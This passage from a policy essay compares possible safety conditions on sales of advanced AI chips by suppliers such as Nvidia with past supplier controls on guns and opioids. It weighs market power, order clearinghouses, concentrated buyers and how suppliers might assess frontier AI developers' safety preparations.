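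Nvidia has far more market power than Smith & Wesson had. A gun owner who disliked Smith & Wesson's politics could buy a comparable Ruger at the same store, while a developer that leaves Nvidia may have to rewrite software and wait months for chips. Few developers would boycott Nvidia on principle if doing so put them behind their competitors. But Smith & Wesson lost its government support after one election, and a chip designer that imposed conditions because the current administration encouraged it would take the same risk.

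Chips are easier to control than any of these products in one respect. A compounding pharmacy can make the few grams of pentobarbital needed for an execution, and a trafficker can carry several handguns in a bag, but no small workshop can make 10,000 advanced AI chips. A developer that was refused chips would need to buy or rent them in bulk from other companies, which would probably notice. Foundries could also detect an unusual order through the checks that the US government already requires.

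The opioid clearinghouse is the most useful model for chip suppliers. Suppose a developer buys 6,000 chips from Nvidia and 6,000 from AMD. Neither purchase reaches the illustrative clause's threshold of 10,000, and each supplier sees only a medium-sized customer. An independent body that combined the orders would count 12,000 chips. It could tell both suppliers that the developer had crossed the threshold without revealing either company's sales to the other. The opioid distributors accepted such a body as part of a settlement with state governments, and chip suppliers would probably want official approval too, for fear of antitrust suits.

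The comparison fails most clearly on the number and size of the buyers. Tens of thousands of American pharmacies order controlled drugs, and a national distributor that drops one loses a tiny part of its revenue. Nvidia's three largest direct customers provided 44 percent of its revenue in the six months to July 2026. Masters' employees altered orders to keep individual pharmacies supplied, and a manager at a chip company who had to delay a $20 billion customer would be under far greater pressure to find an excuse. The customer's chief executive could also call Nvidia's. Keeping sales staff out of the decision, as the opioid settlement does, would not be enough when the chief executive is in effect the main salesman. An outside assessor or a regulator would have to decide.

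Selling to so few buyers also has advantages. Masters needed software to find suspicious orders among thousands of ordinary ones, and its staff had little time or inclination to investigate each alert. Experienced staff at a chip supplier could review a dozen frontier developers individually every few months. The developers are too well known to buy under false names for long, and each could contest a penalty before it took effect, unlike a pharmacist who does not know the order limit.

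Suppliers of guns and drugs also had simpler facts to check. Lundbeck only had to check whether a prison was on its list, and crime-gun traces and pills per resident can reveal a bad customer without a site visit. Those numbers exist because the products had already caused thousands of deaths, which investigators could count and trace to particular sellers. A careless AI developer might leave no such record before a serious accident, so a chip supplier would have to judge it by its safety preparations.
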